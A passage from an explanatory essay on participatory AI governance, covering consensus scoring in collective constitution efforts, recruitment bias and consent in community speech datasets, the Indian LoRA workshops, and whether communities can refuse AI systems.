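A consensus formula protects only the groups included in its calculation. Polis formed its two groups from voting patterns, so a small minority had no group of its own. If 15 members of a minority belonged to the larger group and all rejected a statement, that group's agreement would fall by only about two percentage points. The organisers could instead define the minority as a separate group, which would give it something close to a veto, but every added group makes agreement harder. With seven groups, a statement that 95% of each group supported would score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and fall below Anthropic's cut-off. Somebody has to decide which divisions deserve this protection, and in India, choosing language, religion or caste would produce very different constitutions.

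Recruitment raises the same problem earlier. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers mostly find participants through organisations, social media and events, which favours people who are already well connected. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, therefore advise organisers to begin by asking whom a project would leave out. In their example, a team that recruited queer speakers through Queer in AI, a network of researchers, would hear mainly from English speakers in richer countries.

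Members of a community may also want opposite things. Publishing recordings of queer speakers could make some of them feel proud and visible, but it could also help people build "gaydar" software, which supposedly identifies who is gay. People who stutter faced a similar choice in the StammerTalk project, where community members argued for making the recordings public. Sheppard and colleagues propose settling in advance which decisions the group will make together and which each speaker will make alone. They haven't yet tried this framework on a dataset, but it suits recordings well, because one person can withhold their voice without stopping anyone else from sharing theirs. It helps less with a chatbot's default answer about marriage between castes, because everyone who asks will get that answer.

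### Can a small project change a global model?

In some workshops, participants have trained models themselves. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops with more than 200 people, run by the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut in India. Participants collected pictures and used them to train LoRA adapters for the image generator Flux. When they asked ordinary generators for a Mughal miniature, they usually got a generic royal court with symmetrical palaces. With their own adapters, they made miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles.

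Prasad and colleagues helped run the project and report no measured comparison, so it is hard to say how much better the images were. The participants chose the pictures and trained the adapters, which gave them something close to citizen control, but only over the adapters. Anyone who uses Flux without an adapter still gets the old default. Participants often commented on the limits of building on commercial models whose training data they couldn't inspect. At one workshop they could offer their pictures for training future models, though no developer has to use them.

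A small group may have more effect by writing a test or a rule than by adding training data. Tattle's 2,000 prompts would be a negligible addition to a pretraining corpus, but every company that runs the ML Commons test in Hindi would see how its model responds to them. The principle on disability is a single sentence, and it applied to a whole family of models. Both approaches depend on a company or consortium willing to listen.

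Money isn't the main obstacle to wider consultation. PRISM paid each participant £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or around £10.50. A company that paid 1,500 people in each of 200 countries at the same rate would spend about £3.2 million, excluding translation and staff. The largest AI companies could easily afford that. The long partnerships that Sloane and colleagues want would cost far more, and the company would also have to let its partners share in its decisions.

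### Can participants say no?

Anthropic invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could propose almost any rule, but they could not vote on whether there should be a chatbot. PRISM and Community Alignment likewise let people say which answer they preferred, but gave them no way to object to employers using such a model to screen job applicants.

Individuals can usually decline to take part, as the consultant who turned Tattle down did. Sloane and colleagues would extend this right to the unnoticed work that people do for AI systems. Companies would have to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. Withdrawing later is harder. Sheppard and colleagues ask how speakers could withdraw or update their recordings, which matters especially to people whose voice or gender identity changes. An organiser can delete a recording, and a licence like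 Te Hiku's can forbid some uses, but neither removes what a model has already learned from the recording.

A community can refuse a system only if it has some power over the people who want to build it. The workers who began participatory design could organise and withhold their labour. Hollywood's actors and screenwriters did this in 2023, when they went on strike partly to limit how studios could use AI in place of their work. Most communities affected by cultural bias have no such leverage. AI companies don't depend on the labour of Dalits or Quechua speakers, and they can copy whatever those groups have put on the web. A community that holds something a company can't get elsewhere, such as an archive of recordings, can bargain over it. Others need a law or public pressure to make companies respect their refusal.
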